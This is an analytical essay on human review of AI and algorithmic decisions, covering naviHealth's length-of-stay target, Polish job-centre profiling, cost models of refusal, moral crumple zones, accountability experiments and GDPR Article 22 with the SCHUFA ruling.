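Suppose the payments company notices that its purchasing agent is right 98% of the time and asks the reviewer to approve 98% of payments. On an average day, the reviewer can then refuse eight payments, which is also the number that are wrong. Then a faulty update scrambles the supplier list, and 40 payments are wrong in one day. A reviewer who keeps to the target still refuses only eight, so at least 32 wrong payments are approved.

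After the eighth refusal, each further one brings a penalty, D, whether it is right or wrong. D therefore works like the extra work C in the cost model, and the refusal threshold becomes

p > (F + C + D) / (B + F)

With B = 5, F = 3 and C = 1, a D of 2 raises the threshold from 50% to 75%. A D of 4 raises it to 100%, so the reviewer approves even payments that are certainly wrong.

### The 1% target at naviHealth

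UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, a company that manages care after a hospital stay for people in Medicare Advantage plans. These plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the public insurance for older and disabled Americans. NaviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of 6 million earlier patients and estimates how many days they will need in a nursing home. A case manager gathers the medical records, runs the tool, and either asks for more days or recommends that payment end. A physician then makes the final decision. Refusing the tool's output means paying for care beyond the date it projected.

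In a series for the health news site STAT, Ross and Herman (2023) cite internal documents showing that naviHealth set each case manager a target for how closely patients' stays should match the projections. In 2022, the combined stays of a case manager's patients could exceed the projected total by up to 3%, and in 2023 by less than 1%. Under the 2023 target, if the tool projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay no more than 101. If one of them needed eight more days than projected, the other nine would have to leave a combined total of at least seven days early.

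The 2023 total also included patients who soon went back to hospital, so a patient who relapsed within days would have improved the case manager's figures. As Ross and Herman describe it, the target also set a maximum but no minimum, so it discouraged only disagreement that cost the insurer money.

Good judgment alone would not reliably meet a target this tight. Suppose the tool is right on average, with a mean stay of 17 days, but patients' needs vary around that mean with a standard deviation of 8 days. (The 8 is invented.) One case manager whom Ross and Herman interviewed had 27 patients at a time, which would mean roughly 50 a month or 600 a year. If every patient stayed exactly as long as necessary, chance alone would push the total over the limit this often:

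| Period | 3% target | 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| One month (50 patients) | 33% | 44% |
| One year (600 patients) | 6% | 30% |

NaviHealth showed case managers their results month by month. Under these assumptions, a case manager who made no mistakes would miss the 1% target in more than four months out of ten. If the tool underestimated stays by 2%, the same person would miss the target in 70% of years. They could reliably meet it only by getting some patients out early.

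### What happened to people who disagreed

Former employees told Ross and Herman that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal, even if the patients qualified for the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her dismissal does not show whether missing the target alone would have led to it. Others said managers questioned whether employees who repeatedly tried to extend care needed retraining, a response that assumes the tool was right.

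Case managers could ask for more days, but those interviewed said physicians denied most of their requests. In 2021, staff in at least two states complained internally that naviHealth was ending payment for patients the staff had marked as not ready to leave, including two who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing." A senior manager later told STAT that the company was unaware of these complaints and that it trains physicians to read every document in a case.

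In the escalation model, this means that s, the probability that a refusal survives, is low. A failed request took time and might annoy a supervisor, while a successful one added days to the case manager's total and so made their record against the target look worse.

Patients could also appeal to an outside contractor, and a successful appeal usually added several days to the stay. Lynch said a supervisor told her that her patients appealed too often and asked whether she was finding out why. A case manager who followed the tool exactly could therefore still get into trouble if the family appealed the decision.

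A different rule limited the staff who handled requests for admission to a nursing home for rehabilitation. Until November 2023, they could not approve these requests for most permanent nursing home residents and had to send them to a physician. One current and one former employee said the physicians nearly always denied them. NaviHealth rejected that description, saying these cases were more complex, but also said it did not know its denial rates.

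### What UnitedHealth denies

UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. It told STAT that medical directors make every decision to deny care, using Medicare's criteria, and that no such decision depends on a tool or a single performance measure. A spokesperson said the 1% target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. If a case manager missed the target, the spokesperson said, supervisors would look more closely at the reasons, and they would not apply the target to an individual patient's care.

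The company and its former employees therefore agree that the target existed. They disagree about what happened to people who missed it, and the evidence on that is weaker. Ross and Herman had documents for the numbers, but they relied for the consequences on a handful of former employees, most of them anonymous, who may be unhappier than those who stayed. Several also said they found the tool useful for understanding patients and objected only to how the company applied it.

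UnitedHealth's defence also has a gap. Even if physicians applied Medicare's criteria correctly to every request for more days they reviewed, patients would still lose care they were entitled to if case managers had learned not to make the requests.

Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), they allege that the company set the 1% target and disciplined and dismissed people who deviated from the tool. They cite STAT for both claims, so the lawsuit is not an independent source. They also allege that the tool has a 90% error rate, and elsewhere say that over 90% of denials are reversed when patients challenge them. But people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the reversal rate does not measure how often the tool is wrong. Their estimate that about 0.2% of policyholders appeal comes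 from a study of a different type of insurance plan.

In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims, holding that federal Medicare law displaced them, but it let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith continue. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true, so the decision does not establish that naviHealth disciplined anyone for disagreeing.

### The Senate's letter of July 2026

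Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026), raised the matter again in a letter to the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm. They recall that the subcommittee's 2024 investigation, which covered more than 280,000 pages from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, found ways in which employees "may have been pressured" to follow machine recommendations. The wording is cautious, even though the senators had access to internal emails and strategy documents.

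The letter also gives new figures from a federal inspector general, based on requests from June 2024. UnitedHealthcare denied 12.9% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, compared with 12.6% in 2022. It reversed 99.7% of the denials that patients appealed. NaviHealth denied admission to people who already lived in nursing homes more than three times as often as it did to other members, although it had returned some discretion over such cases to its front-line staff seven months earlier. Without the earlier rate, we can't tell whether the gap had narrowed, but the change had not closed it.

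These figures concern admission to care, while the 1% target concerned the length of stay, so they don't measure the target's effect. The senators have asked for records that might help measure it. They want to know what UnitedHealthcare has done since October 2025 to stop predictive tools from unduly influencing its clinicians, and how often patients who win an appeal receive another notice ending their care.

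### Agreement without a target in Poland

Staff in the Polish job centres almost always agreed with their profiling software, and recording every disagreement seems to have been enough to produce this result. The software assigned each job seeker to one of three groups based on the answers to 24 questions. It took eight answers from existing records, and a client counsellor entered the other sixteen during an interview. About a third of job seekers ended up in the third group, which had access to almost none of the usual support.

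The labour ministry had tuned the formula to place fixed proportions of people in each group, at first 20% in the first, 60% in the second and 20% in the third. Counsellors who moved somebody out of the third group were therefore also disrupting a plan for dividing the budget. They probably did not know this, because the ministry kept the formula secret until a court ordered its release.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite an early ministry figure that counsellors changed the computed group in 0.58% of cases. Later figures were higher but stayed below 4%. To change a group, the counsellor had to type a justification, which took time. The ministry could see each change, and the software displayed a warning that every change was recorded.

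Even so, 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one result. With an average of 234 job seekers per counsellor, a change rate of 0.58% comes to about 1.4 changes each. If all counsellors had been equally likely to make changes, about 74% would have made at least one. This estimate is rough because a caseload is not the same as a number of interviews, but it suggests that some counsellors changed results repeatedly and others never did.

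Local offices treated the computer's result differently, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article from a group that studies automated decisions. Staff in many areas took it as final, while others used it as one part of a broader assessment or adjusted it to what the job seeker expected. Staff mostly lacked the time to consider each result, and they also feared trouble from supervisors if somebody later questioned a change.

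The managers who banned overrides for fear of scrutiny did not take direct orders from the ministry, since job centres belonged to local government, but the ministry could see who had overridden its software. Because job seekers had no procedure for appealing against their assigned group, the only mistakes the ministry was likely to notice were those made in overrides, and a ban prevented them.

### Four reasons not to override

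Many of the counsellors evidently doubted the algorithm and do not seem to have trusted it too much. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) drew on interviews, documents and statistics and found that they were reluctant to override it even though they were critical of it. An official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch also found that 44% of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work.

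*How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) sorts the influences on such staff into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The Polish case offers plausible examples of each. On policy, the ministry wanted standardised decisions but also wanted counsellors to have the final say. The organisational influences were managers and caseloads. Professionalism would cover how far counsellors saw the decision as their own responsibility, and technology would cover the warning and the compulsory justification. The scheme is a useful correction to research that looks only at errors in people's thinking, but it does not show how much each factor contributed. For example, deleting the green warning might change nothing in a job centre whose manager still banned overrides.

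Counsellors could also disagree without leaving a trace, because they decided how to phrase each question and which preset answer came closest to what the person had said. The preset answers for why someone had difficulty taking a job did not include homelessness. For a homeless client, one counsellor might choose "too much competition" or "lack of job search skills", depending on what she thought the real obstacle was. Some counsellors made sure that homeless clients ended up in the third group, whatever the scoring would have been.

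The 0.58% figure therefore understates how much counsellors influenced the outcome. But hidden disagreement is a poor substitute for an override. The job seeker could not see which answers the counsellor had ticked, and the ministry could not learn from the mismatch that its list had no entry for homelessness. Hidden disagreement could also make the result worse for the job seeker, as it presumably did for many of those steered into the third group.

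### An experiment in which disagreement was cheap

An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, gives reason to doubt that reviewers will use their judgment well once their employer stops punishing them for it. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) asked 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some worked without an AI, while others received recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair.

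The participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Those who used the fair AI showed less gender bias but just as much nationality bias. Having an AI did not change how likely people were to act on their own preferences.

An earlier account from the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, reports that participants largely ignored the AI's advice. They were not rubber-stamping it, but they were no more likely to reject unfair advice than fair advice. Even a reviewer who is completely free to refuse has to recognise what is wrong with a recommendation, and a single biased recommendation often looks ordinary.

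Gaudeul and colleagues followed the experiment with interviews and workshops. The EDPS reports that employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness, whether those interests were stated or implicit. This is weaker evidence than the experimental results because it comes from conversations with volunteers about their work. It still matters for deployers because it suggests that reviewers may defer to the company even without an agreement target. A loan officer may let a discriminatory rejection stand because they believe the bank wants caution, although no manager has told them so.

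Me-too compliance is hard to detect from the outside because nobody has given an instruction that an investigator could find. The EDPS concludes that an organisation must treat oversight as a real safeguard, and it includes stable contracts and fair wages among the conditions reviewers need.

### Errors that nobody complains about

Two economic theories about public servants, neither of which mentions AI, help to explain which decisions a worried official will tend to make. In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) starts from the fact that supervisors often find out about errors through complaints. People who wrongly lose a benefit will complain, but those who wrongly receive one will not. An official who wants to avoid complaints therefore gives people what they ask for, including some who should not get it.

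Suppose that a wrongly denied claimant complains and wins 80% of the time, while an audit catches a wrongly paid claim only 5% of the time, and that the official suffers the same penalty in both cases. If x is the probability that a claim is invalid, paying it brings an expected penalty proportional to 0.05x, and denying it brings one proportional to 0.8(1 − x). Denying is better for the official only if

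x > 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.05)

which is about 94%. If audits caught wrong payments as often as complaints exposed wrong denials, the threshold would be 50%.

Prendergast shows that an organisation may respond sensibly to this bias in ways that look bad from outside. It may ignore some legitimate complaints, delay decisions, or tilt its investigations against the people who complain. He also argues that organisations rely on officials mainly where they can't trust customers to choose for themselves, and that complaints are a poor guide to errors in those same cases.

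*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2009) models the effect of reputation instead of direct penalties. In the model, officials care about the public but also want others to think them competent. Their mistakes become visible only if an interest group protests, or "squawks". Officials who are unsure of their judgment therefore choose whatever keeps the group quiet, even when the evidence points the other way.

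She tested this on the commissions that regulate electricity prices in US states. When a power company's costs fall, the commission should review its prices and lower them. The company will object loudly if the commission cuts them too far, but households rarely know enough about costs to notice that they are paying too much, so the commission can avoid complaints by leaving prices alone. Commissioners with longer terms have less reason to worry about their next appointment, so Leaver's theory predicts that they will hold more reviews. The rival theory, that companies gradually win regulators over, implies that long terms are dangerous.

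Leaver found that longer terms went together with more price reviews and lower household electricity bills, as her theory predicts. This doesn't prove that longer terms were the cause, because states with long terms may differ from others in ways that also affect prices. If the result carries over to reviewers of AI systems, a person on a six-month contract will refuse less often than a permanent employee with the same doubts, at least where refusing is what provokes complaints. This is a more specific reason for the EDPS's advice about stable contracts than general fairness to workers.

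### When approving is the quiet option

Whether a nervous reviewer approves or refuses depends on who notices each decision and whether they can affect the reviewer's career, so these theories do not always predict rubber-stamping.

| The system proposes to | Who may object to an approval | Who may object to a refusal | Quiet option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a supplier | Often nobody | The supplier and the colleague who ordered the goods | Approve |
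| Put a job seeker in the third group | The job seeker, who has no appeal | A manager or the ministry | Approve |
| End payment for a nursing-home stay | The patient's family | A supervisor who tracks length of stay | Approve, if the supervisor matters more |
| Block a customer's bank card | The customer, at once | Nobody, unless fraud follows | Refuse |
| Release a defendant before trial | The public, if the defendant commits a crime | The defendant | Refuse |

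The bank card example shows that complaints can protect people from an AI system. If a reviewer approves a needless block, the customer phones within the hour, so the reviewer has a good reason to look carefully. But the prospect of complaints may also lead the reviewer to refuse justified blocks. In bail cases, if judges expect to share the blame with the algorithm, its recommendation to release can change which choice brings them less trouble.

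At naviHealth, the length-of-stay target pushed reviewers towards paying for less care. Complaints should have had the opposite effect, because patients and nursing homes objected to denials and nobody objected to an unnecessarily long stay. But according to the former employees, supervisors treated a high number of appeals as a sign that the case manager had failed to prepare the family, so complaints did not count as evidence of a wrong denial.

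### The case for counting disagreements

An insurer's best defence of such a target is Prendergast's theory. If families and nursing homes protest only when payment ends, case managers will tend to extend everyone's stay. Nursing homes had long profited by keeping patients longer than necessary, and most people prefer to recover at home. Ignoring this would waste money, so an insurer could reasonably want some pressure towards shorter stays.

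When people disagree with a system, their answers can also be worse than the system's. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment who had the better AI would have made more correct decisions if they had always followed it. If one reviewer refuses ten times as often as colleagues with similar cases, a manager has good reason to ask why. The reviewer may be treating some people unfairly.

UnitedHealth says it used its target roughly this way, as a reason to look more closely. That can work if the supervisor is willing to conclude that the case manager was right and the projection wrong. Ross and Herman's interviewees describe supervisors who asked only what the case manager could have done to get the patient out on time.

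An insurer worried about needless stays could instead have independent clinicians re-examine a random sample of cases, including stays that ran past the projected date and stays that ended on it. The insurer would then learn which extensions were unjustified and which patients had left too soon. A target for total days can't provide this information because it counts a week of necessary antibiotics the same as a week of needless delay.

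## Blame without control

When a wrong payment at the payments company comes to light, the approval record shows the reviewer's name and the time of the click, but not who decided that one person should handle 400 payments a day. An auditor who follows the record will question the reviewer first and may never question the manager who made that decision.

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

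Here the reviewer is the actor and the auditor is the forum. Suppose the auditor asks why the company paid for goods that never arrived, and the reviewer honestly answers that a careful check takes five minutes and they had one. The exchange meets every part of Bovens's definition, but it can't lead to much improvement because the reviewer has no power over the target. If the company dismisses them, their replacement will also let through about 6.6 wrong payments a day. The problem is worse if the forum is the manager who set the target, because the manager would then be judging a failure they helped to cause. The company could avoid this by making the manager answer to the auditor for the target, just as the reviewer answers for the approvals.

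### Three Mile Island

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At 4 a.m. two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's water circulation. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed, but the valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position.

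The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and switched off the remaining emergency pumps. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than 16 hours, and over a third of its uranium core melted.

Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But the clogged pipe had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor. They had also told workers to cut corners on valve tests to save time and money. The operators had no say in these decisions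 or in the design of the control room that misled them.

Elish chose famous accidents and studied how the public saw them, so the cases do not show how often blame lands on the wrong person or what courts would decide. In a counterexample Elish gives, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the lawsuits and press coverage blamed the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and investigators had spent months on the causes by the time the public heard about it. A reviewer is more exposed to blame than those technicians, because the bad proposal was on the screen when the reviewer approved it.

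Working with an AI can also reduce the blame a person gets. MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022) reports that AI input diffused users' perceived responsibility for racial bias.

### Quasi-automation and liability sinks

*Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems that are fully automated except for a human who rubber-stamps the result. One of its examples is the driver of a self-driving car, who must be ready to take over. Studies found that drivers need about 10 seconds to regain basic control and 30 to 40 seconds for adequate control. A driver can therefore do little about a crash that develops in five seconds, but may still be liable for it.

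Another example is police who search airline passengers flagged by software that uses booking records and social media data. In theory the officers can ignore the software, but Wagner thinks they hardly ever do, partly because the police use the searches to test whether the software is right. The officers are still personally liable for mistakes, while Wagner found no framework for holding the software's developers liable. The evidence for this example is weaker than for the one about drivers, because Wagner relies partly on conversations with people who know the field.

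Wagner proposes seven signs of quasi-automation:

- The person has little time for each decision.
- They lack the qualifications for the task.
- They carry a lot of legal liability if it goes wrong.
- They get little support, such as psychological help for people who review disturbing images.
- They have to adapt to the system more than it adapts to them.
- They cannot see all the relevant information.
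- They lack the authority to change the decision, or hardly ever use it.

Heavy liability is on the list because, Wagner reasons, an organisation that gives somebody plenty of liability but no time or information may be employing them mainly to take the blame. Its inclusion is surprising, since one might expect the people with the most power to have the most responsibility. Rare disagreement is a less reliable sign, because a careful reviewer will also seldom refuse if the system is nearly always right.

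Wagner concludes that people with little agency should not carry heavy liability, and points to aviation as a field that handles this better. An EU regulation on reporting aviation incidents calls for a "just culture", in which front-line staff escape punishment for actions in keeping with their training and experience, but not for gross negligence or wilful violations.

Tom Lawton and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in a 2024 article in the *Future Healthcare Journal*. Usually, an AI recommends a treatment and a clinician makes the final decision. They argue that this can reduce the clinician to a "sense check" on the AI and make them a "liability sink", legally accountable for recommendations they could neither fully understand nor control. Their argument is a warning about where this arrangement leads, and it does not establish that courts already treat clinicians this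 way. A clinician who examines the patient has information the AI may lack, so they are often in a stronger position than the payments reviewer.

### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, fourteen emphasise that staff must keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green's argument against them has three steps:

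1. People cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies assign to them.
2. The policies therefore make flawed algorithms look safe, and they shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff.
3. Agencies should instead have to justify an algorithm, and show that any human oversight of it works, before they use it.

Green cites cases in which human reviewers trusted an algorithm too much and others in which they overrode one badly. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two working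 alone. That average does not show whether people stop rare, disastrous errors, and stopping those errors may be the reason to have a reviewer.

Some evidence also counts against the premise, and Green mentions part of it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Green also notes that the county requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides, so this extra work does not always stop people from disagreeing with the algorithm.

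Working conditions may explain some of the failures. US patent examiners granted more applications when they had less time for each. Green also says in Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) that human overseers have tight schedules and many cases. If workload is the cause, people cannot oversee algorithms because they lack the time, just as nobody can check 400 invoices in a day at five minutes each.

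Green reasonably replies that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and that judging someone else's prediction is harder than making one's own. The European Commission's hiring and lending experiment supports this, since participants who were free to disagree followed the discriminatory AI as often as the fair one. But the argument works best for predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. Many reviewers check facts instead, such as whether a delivery note exists, which anyone can do in five minutes. There is much better evidence that people often fail at oversight than that their failure is inevitable.

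Policies that require human oversight may shield bad systems from scrutiny. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely a defendant is to be arrested again, provided they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score that never changes a sentence is useless. If scores do change sentences, the court should have asked whether the tool was good enough, even if judges kept their discretion.

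Green illustrates shifted responsibility with a case from Detroit, where police wrongfully arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. All three companies behind the software blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said that the detective and the commanding officer had since faced discipline. The chief also admitted that the software was wrong 96% of the time. The department's leaders had chosen to use it even though it was known to be less accurate on Black faces and Detroit had the largest share of Black residents of any US city.

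These cases show that officials and companies point to a human when somebody criticises their software. UnitedHealth did too, saying that medical directors make every decision to deny care. The cases do not show that agencies would have given up the software without a human to point to. Australia introduced the online version of Robodebt even though that version removed much of the human review. The blame does not always stay with front-line staff either, since patients are suing Cigna and UnitedHealth themselves.

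Green proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm is acceptable at all, whether it is trustworthy, and how much individual judgment the decision needs. If an algorithm would be safe only with frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or drop it. If staff will work with the algorithm, the agency must run laboratory tests of people using it, first laypeople and then practitioners, and plan how to monitor its use afterwards. The public or an elected body must then approve the report. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the City Council's approval before using surveillance technology.

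This holds the people who choose the system accountable, which is a clear improvement on questioning only the reviewer. But Green gives no evidence that such approvals prevent harm, even though the proposal asks agencies for evidence. A council that receives dozens of long technical reports might well approve them without scrutiny. Laboratory tests could also mislead the council. A payments reviewer who catches every error when given five minutes per payment would pass, but would catch only 17% of errors if the company then allowed one minute and the checks fell at random. The tests would have to reproduce the real workload, and the agency would need new approval to increase it.

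### Does personal accountability make people more careful?

Many managers would draw the opposite lesson and make reviewers answer personally for everything they approve. The flight-simulation experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gives them some support. The students had an automated aid that sometimes failed to report a problem and sometimes recommended the wrong action. Accountability for overall performance or accuracy reduced automation bias, so students missed fewer of the unreported problems and followed fewer of the wrong recommendations.

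Without accountability, such errors can be very common. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a related experiment in which 80 students, half of whom had an aid, each dealt with 100 events in a flight simulator. On six events the aid gave no warning. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, and students without it missed 0.2. On another six events the aid gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Students followed the instruction about four times out of six, although they knew that the other instruments were always right and that the aid could be wrong.

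Results for professionals are less encouraging. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested pilots in simulated flights and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on performance. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students who were not held accountable.

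The students in the flight simulator could catch a bad instruction by looking at another part of the same screen. Accountability gave them a reason to look, and looking took very little time. The payments reviewer, however, needs five minutes to check and may have to phone the warehouse.

The cost model shows what difference this makes. Let L be the penalty for approving a payment that turns out to be wrong. The reviewer now refuses if

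p > (F + C) / (B + F + L)

If B = 5, F = 3 and C = 1, adding an L of 12 lowers the refusal threshold from 50% to 20%, so the reviewer acts on doubts they would otherwise have kept to themselves. It also makes checking more attractive. When 2% of payments are wrong, the value of a conclusive check to the reviewer rises from 0.08 to 0.32.

But raising L does not give the reviewer more time. For a payment they have no time to examine, p is the average error rate of 2%. They will keep approving such payments until L reaches 192, when the threshold also falls to 2%. Above 192, it is safest for them to refuse every payment they have not checked, and most of the company's suppliers go unpaid. Accountability can therefore help a reviewer who has time to spare. It also does little for a reviewer who lacks power, because if their manager releases every refused payment, they cannot stop a wrong one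 however much they fear the blame.

The effect of accountability also depends on whom the reviewer has to satisfy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions, but not always for the better, and that it sometimes leads people to conform to the views of those they answer to. Lerner (2003) argues that accountability can reduce bias, have no effect, or make matters worse, depending on the conditions. NaviHealth's case managers answered to supervisors who wanted stays to match the tool's projections, so stricter accountability would presumably have led the case managers to agree with the tool more often.

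### An AI employee called ALEX-3

Reviewers may also check less if they no longer think of the work as theirs. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisational or workflow charts. The researchers then gave managers the same five documents, which had built-in errors, and 20 minutes to review them. They told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an AI employee called ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee called Alex had.

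Among all 813 managers in the analysis, the AI employee label had no significant effect on the main outcomes. It did have an effect among managers whose organisation charts already listed AI agents. The right-hand column below shows the average for the AI tool label plus the estimated effect.

| Managers whose organisations list AI agents | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (0 to 1) | 0.44 | 0.37 |
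| Share of errors caught | 37% | 30% |
| Asked for another reviewer when this could cost them money | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility they assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility they assigned to the AI | 19% | 27% |

The accuracy score combines the share of errors caught with the share of flagged passages that were actual errors. It fell from 0.44 to 0.37, the 16% decline that Wiles and colleagues report. The human employee label caused no such decline, so the drop wasn't simply due to managers relaxing because a subordinate had done the work.

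The result is tentative. If 23% of the 813 managers belonged to this group, only about 60 people in the group saw each label. Organisations that put AI on their charts may also differ from others in ways that affect the result, although Wiles and colleagues found that AI use, industry and company size did not produce the same pattern.

The rise in escalation was often sensible, although it looks like buck-passing. Managers earned money for requesting another reviewer if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost money if they had caught most of them. With the AI employee label, the share in this group who made the right choice rose by about 17 percentage points. They seem to have sensed that they had checked badly. Escalating is reasonable if the second reviewer reads the documents carefully, but dangerous if that person also thinks the work is someone else's.

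Elish's operators took the blame for things they did not control. These managers, by contrast, fully controlled their own review but felt less responsible for it, even though nobody can discipline ALEX-3 or take it to court. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles recommends that every agent have a human owner who is responsible when it does something wrong. That would make it harder for managers to treat the agent's errors as someone else's problem. But if the payments company named its reviewer as the purchasing agent's owner and still sent them 400 payments a day, it would create a moral crumple zone. The owner would also need the power to limit how many payments the agent proposes and to switch it off.

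## What the law requires of a reviewer

A company may have a legal reason to name a human owner or reviewer for its AI system. Several laws restrict decisions that software makes alone, and others require a person to decide. Most of them protect individuals whose job, credit, benefits or medical care is at stake, so they do little for a company that pays its suppliers through an AI agent or for a programmer who uses a coding agent.

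Suppose instead that an employer's AI system proposes to reject 2,400 job applications a day. Each rejection needs approval from a recruiter, who has a button for refusing it. Reading an application properly takes five minutes, but the recruiter has only 10 seconds for each. The legal position depends on whether the law requires only that the recruiter have a way to refuse, or also enough time to review each application.

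### Article 22 and the regulators' guidelines

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. The preamble mentions online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

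The GDPR doesn't define "solely". In the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), the Article 29 Working Party, a group of European regulators, did not accept the literal reading, under which one click from the recruiter would put a rejection outside Article 22. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, human oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the person must have the "authority and competence to change the decision" and assess all the relevant data. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* adds that a company cannot escape Article 22 by having employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

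The recruiter has formal authority and may be competent, but nobody can assess all the relevant data in an application in 10 seconds if it takes five minutes to read. The guidelines therefore implicitly require enough time for the review, although they set no minimum.

The guidelines are much less clear about incentives. Suppose a recruiter has five minutes per application but loses a bonus for overruling the system too often. A regulator could decide that this recruiter has no real authority, or that the recruiter meets the guidelines because they read the whole file and may change the result. The guidelines do not bind courts, but they show how regulators are likely to approach a complaint.

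### The credit score that was already a decision

A bank refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated her score, SCHUFA described its method in broad terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

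In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The score therefore played a determining role, and any human at the bank became involved only after the decision that mattered had been made.

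The CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency would not have to explain how it calculated the score, and the bank could not explain this because it generally doesn't know. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

This approach implicitly covers workload and incentives. Bank staff may follow a score because they trust it, they have no time, or their manager punishes exceptions, and in each case they draw on it strongly. The Polish job centre counsellors changed 0.58% of the computer's results, so they would have had trouble arguing that they did not draw strongly on the computer.

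The ruling is less certain to help the job applicants, because the employer uses its own system and the CJEU stressed that OQ's case involved three parties. The court's reasoning about the gap applies less well to a single company, which can be made to explain its own software. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling also depends heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. An employer could try to show that its recruiters often depart from the system's proposals, and the CJEU did not say what percentage of proposals they would have to follow for their reliance to count as strong.

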